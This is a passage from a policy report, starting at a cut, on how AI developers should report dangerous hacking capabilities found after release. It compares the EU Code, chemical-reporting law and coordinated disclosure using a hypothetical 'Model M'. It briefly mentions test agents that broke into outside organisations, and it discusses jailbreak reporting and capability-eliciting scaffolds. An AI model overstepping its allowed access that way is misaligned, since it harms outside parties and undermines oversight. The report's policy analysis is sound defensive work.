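| Deadline | A reasonable time, plus five business days after approval | Two days after the developer learns of M's involvement |
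| AI Office informed by | 14 June in this example | 14 April |
| Recipient | AI Office | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| Publication | A summary, if it is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk | None required |

If the security firm is one of the developer's outside evaluators, it could normally publish its result as early as 24 May, three weeks before the AI Office received the update. Other hospitals would then learn about M from the firm's website, and neither official channel requires anyone to warn them.

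The AI Office could object that nine weeks is unreasonably long to keep quiet about a dangerous ability. Under the Code, a developer acting in good faith can already send a short interim report immediately and the full one up to 15 business days later, to avoid delaying a model's release. An interim report would be at least as useful when a dangerous ability is discovered after release.

The Code also requires a new Model Report at least every six months for a developer's most capable models. This limits how long the AI Office might go without hearing about a discovery. There are exceptions, for example if the developer will release a more capable model within a month.

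### How a developer could avoid an update

The Code's glossary defines dozens of terms, including "confirmed" and "near miss", but not "materially". Suppose the firm had got M to solve 125 of the 200 applications (62.5%), which is above the developer's forecast of 60% but below its stated limit of 134 applications. The developer could reasonably say that its justification still held. An official who worried about hospitals could just as reasonably disagree, since under the Code every measure should be interpreted in light of the aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk. The AI Office can also issue guidance on unclear concepts, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

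It is also unclear whether an outsider's new scaffold changes a model's capabilities or only shows that the developer had misjudged them. M's weights are the same as in January, and the Code applies to models, not to the systems built around them. But the Code also lists extra tools and computation as things that can change a model's capabilities, and it treats versions with different tools as versions of the same model.

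This hardly matters for the main duty, because a material change and a material inaccuracy are both grounds for an update. It could matter for the six-monthly report, which a developer may skip if the model's capabilities, tendencies and "affordances" haven't changed. A developer's claim that M is the same model as before looks weak when the scaffold supplies tools and computing power, because the Code's examples of affordances include access to both.

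The choice also affects who looks responsible. If M changed after its release, the developer's January tests may have been sound. If the assessment was inaccurate, the AI Office may ask whether the developer met the elicitation standard in Appendix 3.2. The Code's preamble recognises that a serious incident report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but does not say the same about updates to a Model Report. A cautious legal department might therefore find it easier to report an attack than an underestimate of the company's own model.

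Finally, developers can decline to sign the Code, or withdraw their signature at any time. The first 26 signatories included Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French company Mistral, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025), while Meta had announced that it would not sign. Companies outside the Code are still bound by the Act and must show in another way that they assess and reduce systemic risks. They couldn't ignore a dangerous discovery, but they haven't promised to send the AI Office an updated Model Report about it.

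### Enforcement since August 2026

The developers' obligations began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply (Future of Life Institute, 2025, *Overview of the Code of Practice*). Only three of the 12 outside findings counted earlier concern newer models, two about GPT-5 and one about GPT-5.5.

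The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. The Commission asked, among other things, how much access developers give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outside, and how they monitor the use of released models (Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). Measure 3.5 covers most of these subjects, so the answers should give the AI Office some idea of whether developers would notice a discovery like the one about M.

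According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office has also opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build products on other developers' models. A security firm whose product runs on M might be able to use that channel if it thought the developer was ignoring the firm's result.

The first real dispute concerns the agents that broke into outside organisations during OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests. Constantin (2026), citing Euronews, reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the AI Office sent both companies formal requests because it considered the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Some lawyers think that the Act's research exemption covers such testing. That argument would not help M's developer, because M was already on sale when the firm tested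 it.

The AI Office may struggle to read all these reports closely. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter had called for 100 people in the AI safety unit alone.

The public can't easily tell whether a developer has updated a Model Report because of an outside finding, since the full reports go only to the AI Office. GPT-5 would be an obvious case to check, because OpenAI had already signed the Code when it released the model, five days after the obligations began. After XBOW's result, OpenAI may have concluded that its justification didn't depend on GPT-5 being no better than o3 at hacking. The AI Office can now ask OpenAI about this. Each updated report must also include a dated list of changes and the reasons for them, which would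 show whether XBOW's result was one of the reasons.

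## Should a discovery trigger an incident report?

M's developer would probably not have to tell any American authority about the security firm's result, and it might take nine weeks to tell the EU's AI Office. The case for a stricter rule has four premises:

1. Developers' safety reports should contain information that would change other people's estimate of a risk.
2. A confirmed dangerous capability in a widely used model is information of that kind.
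3. The authorities would not otherwise find out in time.
4. Reporting the capability does more good than it costs.

If all four are true, developers should have to report such a capability before anyone uses it to do harm.

Arnold and Llerena make a similar argument in proposing changes to the state laws. They think reporting should depend on how much the information would change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks. They suggest that the laws cover information that is unexpected, that indicates advanced capabilities in high-risk fields such as biology and hacking, or that reveals a failure of safety or security. The firm's result with M would qualify on the first two grounds, because it contradicts the developer's forecast and concerns hacking. Arnold and Llerena were mostly worried about models that companies use internally before release, but their criteria fit released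 models just as well.

Arnold and Llerena would make the reporting duty broad but light. They think the state laws could cover many more kinds of event, because those laws require little more than a date and a short description. They think legislators should save narrow categories for more demanding disclosures. They also want agencies to be able to revise the criteria, because an event that initially surprises everyone may teach agencies little once they understand it.

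*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion. It proposes that developers report evidence of dangerous capabilities to governments, other developers and independent experts, separately from harms and near misses. National security officials who learned of a new hacking or biological capability could then propose further tests or protective measures. Google DeepMind employees helped write the paper, so the idea has supporters inside the industry, though the paper doesn't commit the company to anything. Anthropic has accepted a narrower version by promising to tell US officials about significant jailbreaks, even if they haven't harmed anyone.

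### How the duty works for chemicals

American chemical companies have had a duty like this since 1977, when section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act began to require them to give the EPA information about substantial risks. The duty applies even if nobody is ill and there has been no accident. According to the EPA's guidance in the Federal Register (2003), it begins as soon as any employee who can appreciate the significance of the information obtains it. The company then has 30 days to report, but it must phone immediately if a chemical is contaminating the environment in an emergency.

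The company should not wait for conclusive proof, but the evidence must reliably link the effect to the chemical. In AI, a swap test could provide that link by showing how much of an ability comes from the model. The company also can't consider the chemical's economic benefits when deciding whether a risk is substantial. For the most serious effects, such as cancer, the EPA treats the chemical's presence on the market as sufficient evidence of human exposure. Under an equivalent rule for AI, M's developer couldn't withhold a report on the grounds that customers value M's hacking ability, or that it had no evidence of criminals using the model.

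The EPA received 25,222 initial notices between January 1977 and December 2025, according to its *Supporting Statement for an Information Collection Request*. It now gets about 552 a year from roughly 35 companies. The agency estimates that each notice takes a company 50 hours and costs it about $5,000, mostly for managers' time to evaluate the information. EPA staff spend about seven hours on each. In total, the notices cost companies $2.8 million a year and the agency $500,000. The volume has grown from a previous estimate of 343 notices a year, according to the Federal Register's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026).

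The benefits of the notices are harder to judge. The EPA uses them to choose which chemicals to assess more closely and to write regulations. It also says that many companies have responded to their own findings by warning workers and customers, changing labels or manufacturing methods, running more studies, or halting production. But it doesn't say how many, and some might have done these things without the law.

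Two cases involving the chemical company DuPont show different ways a duty to report can fail. The first concerned PFOA, a chemical used to make Teflon. The EPA (2005) alleged that DuPont had failed to report information about the chemical's risks, some of which it had obtained as early as 1981. DuPont agreed to pay a $10.25 million penalty, then the largest of its kind in the agency's history, and to spend $6.25 million on environmental projects. The company admitted no liability and said it had interpreted the reporting requirements differently, according to *DuPont PFOA Settlement Includes $16.5 Million in Fines, Upgrades* (2005).

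The second concerned GenX, which DuPont introduced to replace PFOA. This time the company did report, sending the EPA 16 notices between 2006 and 2013, including animal studies that found cancer and reproductive problems. The Intercept's *EPA Withheld Reports of Substantial Risk Posed by 1,240 Chemicals* (2021) says that the EPA took no action to protect the public at the time. The agency did not publish its assessments of GenX until October 2021, and it based them largely on those notices. By then, the chemical had got into the drinking water of more than a million people in North Carolina.

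The EPA has also struggled to process the notices. In 2019 it almost entirely stopped publishing them, and by late 2021 it had received at least 1,240 more. Two of its scientists told The Intercept that the notices did not trigger an immediate response, and one of them said they were going into a "black hole". The agency denied this and said its staff did review the notices, but admitted it lacked the resources to publish them. The EPA (2022) later published the missing notices and promised to post new ones almost immediately. The EPA (2025) then announced that it had cleared a backlog of more than 3,000 notices awaiting internal review and had marked 920 of them as high interest. The agency nevertheless claims in its supporting statement that staff review every notice shortly after it arrives.

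Companies also failed to file some required reports. In 1991, the EPA offered to limit the total penalty for companies that searched their files for information they should already have sent. By 1996 it had settled with 123 companies, which suggests that underreporting had been common.

Section 8(e) therefore shows that a government can maintain a reporting duty triggered by knowledge for almost 50 years at modest cost. It is much weaker evidence that the reports prevent harm.

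### Does an incident report imply fault?

In this argument, a report is a source of information, but many people also expect an incident report to establish blame. M's developer may have done nothing wrong. It could have tested M carefully and made a reasonable forecast that turned out too low.

Wei and Heim examined incident reporting in nine American industries and found that few systems are meant both for learning from events and for holding people responsible for them. The two goals tend to require opposite designs, because people who expect a fine are less likely to volunteer what they know.

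This is a good reason to avoid the word "incident". A rule could call the document a capability notice instead. Lawmakers can also penalise a failure to report without penalising the discovery. Seven of the eight counts in the DuPont settlement concerned failures to report information, and DuPont could have avoided them by sending the EPA its studies. Developers would still worry that a notice could show a court when they learned of a danger, but their internal messages would often show the same thing.

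### Would there be too many reports?

Nearly every new frontier model is better at something dangerous than the one before, which is a problem for Arnold and Llerena's proposal. Taken literally, a duty to report any sign of advanced hacking ability would apply to most frontier models on the day they are released.

Chemical companies and industry associations made a similar complaint when the EPA proposed new guidance on contamination in 1993. They said they couldn't tell routine releases from reportable ones, and asked for as many "bright lines" as possible. 3M told the EPA in a recent consultation that the guidance is still confusing, and lawyers also see ambiguities in it, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA to Revise Guidance on Chemical Risk Reports Companies Submit* (2026). Governor Hochul objected to the first version of New York's AI law for much the same reason.

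*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), which concerns a hypothetical government-led project, recommends listing exactly which capabilities developers must report and which tests should detect them. It also recommends setting the reporting level well below the level at which development or deployment would have to pause. Officials would then hear about a capability while they still had time to decide what to do.

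A list of reportable capabilities can't include a danger that nobody has thought of. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) calls for reporting criteria that are broad enough to cover unforeseen risks without making risk assessment more complicated. A rule could combine a list of specific capabilities with a general clause for unexpected ones that are similarly serious. To exclude trivial improvements, it could include an exemption like the EPA's for findings that merely confirm a well-established effect.

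The number of reports would probably be manageable. If developers sent 100 notices a year and the regulator spent 40 hours on a first look at each, the work would take 4,000 hours, about as much time as the EPA spends on its chemical notices. Two full-time employees could do it. Full checks would take longer, but only some notices would need them. A broader scheme can be far more expensive. The California report cites an estimate that administering and reviewing mandatory reports of cyber incidents will cost the US government billions of dollars over ten years.

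The risk of receiving too many reports is a reason to set a high threshold and cover only a few fields. It would justify rejecting a rule that covered every improvement, but not one limited to large, previously unreported increases in dangerous abilities.

### Would the authorities find out anyway?

XBOW announced its GPT-5 result on its own website, so if OpenAI had reported it to the government, the report might have contained only information that was already public.

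Elementis, a chemical company, won a case on similar grounds. An EPA judge had fined it $2,571,800 for failing to report a study of chromium's effects on health. The agency's appeals board reversed the penalty, as Bell (2015) describes in *Environmental Appeals Board Issues Major Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) 8(e) Decision*. The board held that the EPA's own guidance had told companies the agency was already adequately informed about this kind of information, according to *Why Is There So Much Confusion About TSCA 8(e) Reporting* (EHS Daily Advisor, 2015).

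The EPA's guidance also exempts information that comes entirely from sources such as scientific journals and the news media. It doesn't mention companies' own websites, so a post like XBOW's might not be exempt. Leaving such posts out of the exemption seems sensible, because officials may not know about a risk even when it has been described publicly. DuPont's studies of GenX were in the EPA's own public database, but the agency appeared to be unaware of them.

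A public post also usually lacks information that only the developer has. In M's case, a regulator would want to know whether the developer could reproduce the result, whether customers had already used M this way, and whether existing safeguards would stop them. If the finding was already public, the developer could send a link to it and answer those questions on one page.

The case for reporting is stronger when nobody has published the finding. A customer may tell only the developer, or the developer's own staff may make the discovery after release. Without a duty to report, the government learns of such findings only by chance, as it did when Amazon's chief executive mentioned the weakness in Fable 5's safeguards.

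A developer that has signed the EU Code already has to update its Model Report, so it could reasonably object to writing a second full report. But the update can arrive too late, and the American state laws don't require one. The EPA handles this kind of overlap by generally excusing a company from sending a section 8(e) notice if another law requires it to give the agency the same information in time, usually within 30 days. An AI rule could likewise accept a prompt update in place of a notice.

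A short notice would also partly address the California Chamber of Commerce's complaint about the 15-day deadline. Arnold and Llerena suggest that the developer could send a simple notice first and the details later if a quick report would interfere with fixing a problem.

### Would developers test less?

A company that tests more will have more to report, so a duty to report only known dangers gives companies a reason to test less. The EPA, for example, receives nearly all of its notices from large and medium-sized companies, mainly because they can afford the toxicity tests that produce most of the reportable information. The agency estimates that the reporting burden on most small companies is effectively zero.

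The EPA says negligence or deliberately avoiding information is no excuse. To enforce a similar rule for AI, a regulator would have to show what a prudent developer would have found, but there is much less agreement about how to test models than about how to test chemicals. Developers could also promise less before release, as Ortega concedes about his own proposal.

Arnold and Llerena would set minimum requirements for risk assessments, so that a company couldn't avoid reports by testing carelessly. They would also let companies combine and anonymise reports, so that a company wouldn't suffer for finding a problem. They suggest periodic reporting too, which METR has argued would remove the incentive to rush assessments before a launch. Periodic reports would suit many findings, but a notice about M could not wait for the next quarterly report if hospitals were already at risk.

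A duty to report is also less likely to discourage outsiders' tests than a developer's own. XBOW would have tested GPT-5 whether or not OpenAI wanted it to, because it needed to choose a model for its product. Developers could still discourage such work by closing researchers' accounts or restricting tests in their terms of service. The duty to report therefore needs some protection for outside testing and minimum standards for the developer's own, or it might reduce what everyone knows about a model's capabilities.

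### Is a list of dangerous capabilities itself dangerous?

A database of which models can hack hospitals or help make viruses would be worth stealing. Wei and Heim point out that sharing information about security vulnerabilities, and perhaps about AI misuse, can be risky, whereas sharing information about safety hazards is essential for learning. A capability notice can contain both kinds of information. Kolt and colleagues accordingly put the ability to protect highly sensitive information first among the qualities a government recipient needs.

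The EPA posts notices online unless the company claims that the information is confidential. That approach would be unsuitable for AI, where the first notice should be confidential and leave out the method. To warn hospitals, a regulator has to know what kind of software M can break into, roughly how much effort it takes, and whether the developer's safeguards would stop an attacker. It doesn't need the firm's scaffold or prompts, and a laboratory that needs them to check the claim could get them directly from the firm.

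In biology, even a short description of a discovery might give someone a dangerous idea, so talking to officials with security clearance may be better than sending a written notice. If an agency can't keep such information secret, developers shouldn't send it the details. This can rule out a particular report to a particular agency, but somebody in government could still receive it. Secrecy also offers little protection if the finding is already on a company's website.

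### What can a report achieve if nobody can withdraw the model?

A report about an open-weight model would be pointless if its only purpose was to get the model off the market.

But people can respond to a danger they can't remove. The GenX assessments that the EPA published in 2021 couldn't remove the chemical from the Cape Fear River, but the agency described them as a step towards a national health advisory for drinking water, and as information its partners could use to protect communities. If M's weights were public, a report could similarly help hospitals decide which software to repair first, and warn other developers before they released models with the same ability. A report can achieve less when a model's weights are open, but reporting early matters more.

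### When the costs would outweigh the benefits

Suppose that a notice about M costs $50,000, including the regulator's checks, which is ten times what a chemical notice costs a company. Suppose also that a successful attack on a hospital does $10 million of damage. The notice is then worth its cost if its chance of preventing one attack is better than 1 in 200. These figures are invented, and they leave out less visible drawbacks, such as tests that developers might stop running. But a notice would not have to prevent attacks often to be worthwhile.

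If nobody acts on a report, it has no chance of preventing an attack, so even a cheap report wastes money, and the government has collected sensitive information for no purpose. This objection would defeat the case for mandatory reporting, while the others mostly limit what developers should report and how. The GenX notices show that nobody may act on a notice even when the company obeys the law, so a legislature that requires developers to report capabilities should also pay for people who can understand the reports and warn those at risk.

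## Who would report, to whom and when

A regulator would need information about Model M from at least two companies. The security firm knows how it got M to break into 140 of the 200 practice applications. The developer can check whether customers have already used M the same way, and it can test M with the safeguards off. If the firm bought its scaffold from a third company, that company knows how many other people have it.

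### The developer, the finder or the scaffold's maker

A legal duty to report fits developers best, because regulators can easily identify them and they can both check the claim and restrict the model. But developers can report only what they know about, and outsiders often make these discoveries.

Requiring finders to report would cover more discoveries, but it would also apply to people like Carter Church, who only wanted to read an old letter. Most amateurs would never hear of such a law, and some researchers who did might stop testing. It seems better to let finders report voluntarily and to protect those who do.

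At present that protection is patchy. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that anyone who probes a model for harmful answers breaks the developer's usage rules. Companies often promise not to sue people who look for security flaws in good faith (a "safe harbour"), but the promise may not cover tests of the model itself. Anthropic's bug bounty policy of May 2026, for example, makes this promise to people who look for flaws in the company's systems, but excludes the model's answers from the programme. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls safe harbours for good-faith researchers essential.

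A company that sells a scaffold may well be the first to notice a dangerous ability, because it tests new models as part of its business, and it is easier to find than a hobbyist. A rule could require the company to tell the model's developer and leave the developer to inform the government. American chemical law similarly places a reporting duty on companies that process or distribute a chemical as well as those that make it. If the model is open-weight, the developer can do little with the news, so the scaffold company should report directly to the government.

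### Where the report should go

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien and others, 2024) gives the most detailed plan, drawing on interviews with 66 experts. "Dual-use" capabilities can be used to protect or to harm. Under the plan, whoever finds one sends the evidence to the developer and to a coordinator, ideally an office in the US government. The coordinator decides how serious the report is and passes it to "defenders", meaning anyone who can reduce the danger, such as a government agency, another AI company or a DNA manufacturer. Each type of danger has a standing working group under a lead agency, so nobody has to work out whom to call during an emergency. A report about M would go to the group for hacking, which the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency might lead.

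Congress has not created the office, which would need, by the plan's estimate, about 15 staff and $8 million a year to handle 100 to 1,000 reports. That is $8,000 to $80,000 per report, far more than the EPA spends on a chemical notice, but the office would also have to build secure systems and recruit AI experts.

Both of the plan's examples involve discoveries before release. In one, a developer finds halfway through training that its model can attack critical infrastructure. The government uses the model to find and repair weaknesses, and when a hostile country builds a similar model a year later, its attacks achieve very little. A discovery after release leaves less time for such repairs. According to the plan, an early warning can prevent harm only if attackers either don't know about the ability or can't get a model that has it. Anyone can already buy access to M, so until the developer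 restricts it, the public's safety depends on attackers not knowing what it can do.

Kolt and colleagues are more specific about who should see which details. In their scheme, governments receive information about how developers build their models, while competitors and independent experts learn only about risks, dangerous abilities and protective measures. Developers must contribute reports to receive those of others. They could also pay a deposit when they join and get it back gradually if they take part in good faith. The scheme includes a safe harbour too, but this one would protect developers from legal liability for what they report.

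The requirement to contribute gives companies a reason to join, but it would work badly in an emergency. If the firm's scaffold also works with a model from a company outside the scheme, that company would not get the warning, even though its model could do just as much damage to a hospital. Urgent warnings should therefore go to every affected developer. Kolt and colleagues would let developers hide their names from competitors, but admit that people might guess a developer's name from the tests.

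FLARE-AI, a system by Longpre and colleagues for people who find problems, is a single online form that can send a report to many developers, security agencies and incident databases at once. Following a 2025 proposal by Longpre and others, it accepts hazards as well as flaws and incidents, so the firm could use it for M even if the developer insisted that nothing was wrong with its model. The form has six compulsory questions. FLARE-AI doesn't store reports centrally, and users can download a report and send it themselves.

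This would save the firm a lot of work if its scaffold brought out the same ability in ten models. It would be less suitable for a biological discovery, because each extra recipient could leak it. FLARE-AI also doesn't prepare reports in the form a particular regulator requires, so a developer with a legal duty to report would still have to file separately.

For M, the developer and the government should get the report first, including the full evidence. Other developers need to know soon afterwards what kind of scaffold to test for. The public can hear about it a little later and doesn't need the method.

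### The channels open in 2026

Few existing channels would suit the firm. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems and found that only three let people stay anonymous. The forms had between seven and 53 fields. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to didn't know about the existing options, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

OpenAI (2026) opened a public programme for safety problems in March. It excludes jailbreaks and has no category for newly discovered capabilities. OpenAI may consider other flaws case by case if they could lead directly to harm and there are "actionable, discrete remediation steps". A newly discovered capability could easily fail that last condition. Anthropic gives researchers an email address for jailbreaks, safety issues and "similar concerns", which is vague enough to include a capability. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Google DeepMind, Meta and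 SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks and problems with a model's answers from their programmes for security flaws. They also tried the feedback buttons in Google's product and found no way to describe a method and no sign that anyone would reply.

Two years earlier, *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* recommended that developers add a capabilities option to their existing reporting forms, explain roughly what counts as dangerous, and say how quickly they will respond. They would also need staff who can tell a new capability from a jailbreak and send each report to the right team.

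Governments' channels mostly concern incidents. Developers and members of the public can report confidentially through California's secure portal, but on its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page, Cal OES invites only reports of critical safety incidents and summaries of risks from internal use. CalMatters (2025) reports that the public can't obtain the incident reports through records requests, and that even the versions for legislators and the governor may leave out what companies call trade secrets. The European Commission has published a template for reporting serious incidents, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models*, but M has not caused a serious incident.

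### What carries over from software flaws

People who find software flaws normally tell the maker privately, agree on a date for publication, and wait while the maker writes a patch. The date stops the maker from burying the report. When Anthropic finds flaws in other people's software, it aims to publish the details after 30 days for serious flaws and 45 days for others, or once a patch is out. If a flaw affects several makers, a neutral body can coordinate them. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has done this since 1988, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a similar clearinghouse for jailbreaks.

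The private warning, the date and the neutral coordinator would all be useful for capability discoveries, but publication would have a different effect. With ordinary software, publication prompts users to install the patch. M has no patch, so publication would alert attackers to an ability they could still use. The delay is useful mainly because it gives hospitals time to repair their own systems and the developer time to build a filter. Its length should depend on how long they need, up to a fixed maximum so that the developer can't keep the finding secret for years. Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreaks accounts for part of this problem by letting reviewers raise the severity if a jailbreak relies on a fundamental capability that will take a long time to patch.

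Deciding what to publish is also harder. A description of a software flaw becomes much less dangerous once most users have installed the patch, but the firm's scaffold could help attackers for as long as any suitable model is available. If the firm withholds the scaffold, other researchers can't check its result, which was one of Rohlf's complaints about the early GPT-4 studies. A coordinator could keep the scaffold and let approved laboratories use it.

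### A short notice, then a checked report

Developers who must report every suspicion in full will waste a lot of time on false alarms, but if they can wait for proof, the government may hear too late.

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of software and connected devices to report in stages when attackers exploit a vulnerability in their products. An early warning is due within 24 hours of the manufacturer learning of the exploitation, a full notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available (European Commission, *Cyber Resilience Act*). The time starts once the manufacturer has made an initial assessment and is reasonably certain of the exploitation (Jones Day, 2026). NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* guidance tells companies not to delay the early warning for a deep technical analysis.

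M's case would not fall under this law, because no attacker is known to be exploiting anything. But a rule for capability discoveries could use the same stages with somewhat longer deadlines, perhaps three days for a notice and 30 for a checked report. The three days could start when the developer receives a claim with a complete record of at least one successful run. An anonymous post without evidence would not start them.

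The notice could fit on one page and would state which model is involved, what it apparently did, who found the capability, whether the method is public, and when the developer expects to finish checking. The second report would give the results of the checks, compare them with the developer's predictions, and describe any new safeguards. It should be due on day 30 even if some tests are still running, because otherwise a developer could delay it by testing slowly.

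Suppose developers receive 100 claims, 20 of them true, and a two-week check passes 18 of the true claims and 12 of the false ones, as in the earlier example. A full report takes 50 hours, as a chemical notice does, and a short one takes two hours.

- If every claim needs a full report, developers spend 5,000 hours, mostly on false claims.
- If only claims that pass the check need one, developers spend 1,500 hours. The government hears about 18 true discoveries at least two weeks late and never hears about the other two.
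- If every claim needs a short notice and those that pass also need a full report, developers spend 1,700 hours, and the government hears about all 20 true discoveries within days.

The third option takes only 200 hours more than waiting for proof. It also sends the government 80 notices that turn out to be wrong, so officials would have to treat each notice as unconfirmed and use only measures they can easily reverse until the second report arrives. In the Fable 5 case, the government imposed export controls about two weeks before Anthropic finished testing other models. If officials had received a written notice with a date for the results, they might have tried something milder first.

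### What the developer can do next

O'Brien and colleagues call the possible responses "deployment corrections" and divide them into five groups, which a developer can combine.

| Deployment correction | How it could work for M |
|---|---|
| Restrict users | Allow attacks on websites only for security firms that the developer has vetted |
| Limit the amount of use | Cap each customer's requests, so that long hacking runs stop early |
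| Restrict abilities or features | Filter out working exploits, or stop customers from fine-tuning M |
| Restrict uses | Cut M off from tools such as a browser |
| Shut down | Withdraw M, and perhaps older versions with the same ability |

Their case of the raised hourly limit, in which users discovered that agents had suddenly become usable, shows how a developer can target a restriction. The company restored the old limit but let emergency services and other critical users it had approved beforehand keep the higher one. It could act quickly because it already had a written plan for users who stretch a model's abilities. Over the next several months it identified the culprits, added other restrictions, and then raised the limit again.

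A cap like this would suit M if M's success depends on long runs, though an attacker could spread the work over many accounts. Exceptions for trusted customers can also fail. In another of O'Brien and colleagues' cases, a company considers keeping its model available to approved customers, but withdraws it completely because attackers could hack into those customers' accounts. This is an obvious concern with a model that is good at breaking into websites.

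Withdrawing a model can be dangerous if a hospital or power company depends on it. O'Brien and colleagues therefore recommend that developers reserve the right in their contracts to restrict a model, and arrange a fallback for critical customers in advance. A company may also hesitate to withdraw a model because its customers could move to a less careful competitor, which is one reason to tell other developers about the capability at the same time.

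If M's weights were public, governments and other companies would have to act instead. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* suggests, for example, testing other models with the same enhancements, strengthening the electricity grid's computer systems, and asking DNA manufacturers to screen orders more thoroughly.

### Model M under three rules

The table compares three rules, with time counted from 12 April 2027, when the firm told M's developer about the discovery. The first rule treats the discovery as a reportable incident and uses the two-stage deadlines above. The second is the EU Code's duty to update the Model Report, with the dates from the earlier example. The third follows software practice, with publication 30 days after the private warning.

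| Rule | Day 1 (12 April) | Day 15 (26 April) | Day 60 (10 June) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident report | The firm and the developer know about the claim | The government has had a notice since 15 April. The developer has repeated the result | The government has had the checked report since 12 May and can warn hospitals |
| Report update | The firm and the developer know about the claim | The developer has repeated the result, but the AI Office may not know | The developer has approved its update. The AI Office gets it by 14 June |
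| Vulnerability disclosure | The firm and the developer know, as does any coordinator the firm has told | The coordinator may have warned other developers. The government may not know | Everyone has been able to read about it since 12 May, including attackers |

The first and third rules would work well together. The government would have almost four weeks to warn hospitals before the firm published, and the developer would know that it couldn't keep the result secret by delaying its checks. Under the second rule, the AI Office would get the most thorough document, but too late to help anyone prepare.

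The firm might instead publish the result on its website on day 1, as XBOW did with GPT-5. Hospitals and attackers would then find out at the same time. Under the first rule, the developer would still have to send its notice within three days, because only the developer could answer officials' questions about M's customers and safeguards.
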